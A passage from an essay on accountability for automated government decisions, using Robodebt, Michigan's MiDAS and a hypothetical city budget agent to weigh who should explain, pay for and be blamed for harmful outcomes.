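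Unlike North Carolina, England no longer relies on personal repayment. Auditors could once make councillors and officials repay unlawful spending, through a penalty called surcharge, but Parliament abolished it under the Local Government Act 2000. An English finance officer who neglects the duty mainly risks their job and professional standing.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of what happens after automation goes wrong. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each one.

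Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits in the second half. The software would count them as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing. It could then turn their benefits into a debt unless they proved otherwise.

In 2021, a Federal Court judge approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, dropped the remaining debts and paid another A$112 million. In September 2025, after the claimants appealed using new evidence from a royal commission, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

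That commission reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the cabinet approved the scheme and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the finding. Voters had already removed the government in 2022, in an election fought over many other issues.

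In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including two former heads of the department that ran the scheme, had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Only the four who still worked in the public service could face penalties, which included fines and demotions. The royal commission had also referred six people to the national anti-corruption commission. The anti-corruption commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate them, but reversed that decision in February 2025 after its inspector criticised how the decision was made.

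Robodebt is weak evidence for a responsibility gap. The formula was simple, people chose it, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it would need new legislation. Frontline staff also raised concerns, including Colleen Taylor, who wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to say that the debts were wrong. The case fits Bovens's problem of many hands much better, because it took years to establish who had known what. Taxpayers funded the compensation, and the officials with the most authority escaped formal penalties because they had left their jobs.

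### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment fraud software, MiDAS, worked in a similar way. From October 2013 to August 2015, it compared claimants' records with employers' reports and sometimes spread a person's earnings over weeks when they hadn't worked. It then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they missed the deadline, it could find them guilty of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $5,000 could owe $25,000 before interest.

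The state's later review found no fraud in 93% of the 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone, compared with 44% of the 31,206 cases that had involved staff. The two sets of cases may have differed from the start, but staff probably prevented some mistakes. They still took part in nearly 14,000 wrong accusations.

The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated decisions had stopped. Claimants also sued companies that had worked on the system in a separate federal case. The head of the unemployment agency was moved to another job in 2017.

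Robodebt and MiDAS both support making the public body pay, because victims could get money back without proving which official was at fault. Bovens gives this as the main advantage of holding the organisation to account. But it also means that the people who chose the system lose little of their own money. In both cases, public bodies used software to accuse individuals, who could show what the accusations had cost them. Residents left with broken sidewalks would find it much harder to claim compensation.

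### Who answers for the sidewalks

Suppose the city had required approval for any transfer that took the total taken from the sidewalk budget above another multiple of $120,000, and the deputy finance officer had approved the third, sixth, ninth and eleventh transfers. The eighth brings the total to exactly $360,000, so it doesn't need approval. The public works department set up the agent, and the department's director chose the weights on 1 September. The vendor updated the model on 28 September. The city cancelled a paving job because of the transfers and now owes the contractor $60,000. The table shows what each position would mean.

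| Position | What they would answer for | Who would pay the $60,000 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council | A $50,000 limit that ignored the running total | The city | Members may not have known about the agent |
| The finance officer | Letting the agent use the finance system | The city | Public works chose the goal |
| The deputy | Approving four transfers, worth $180,000 | The city | The deputy saw only part of the decision |
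| The vendor | The model and its update | The vendor, up to any cap | The update may have changed nothing |
| Defined shares | Each party's own part | For example, $42,000 from the city and $18,000 from the vendor | Nobody has to explain the whole decision |
| Nobody, because of a responsibility gap | Nothing | The city | The loss to sidewalks was foreseeable |

None of these positions works well for all three questions: who should explain the decision, who should pay and who is to blame. The finance officer is the best person to explain the transfers, because finance can get records from both public works and the vendor. The city should pay the contractor, and could try to recover part of the money from the vendor if the update caused the problem.

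The public works director is probably most to blame, though not one of the usual candidates. The director set up the agent and chose weights that put drains ahead of sidewalks. The council deserves some blame for a rule that let the transfers add up, and the deputy's share depends on how much time and evidence were available.

For this to work, the log has to record who chose the goal, and somebody has to take over the goal when that person leaves. If the director has moved to another city, the council can still question the finance officer. But it can't demote the director, just as Australia couldn't demote its former department heads.
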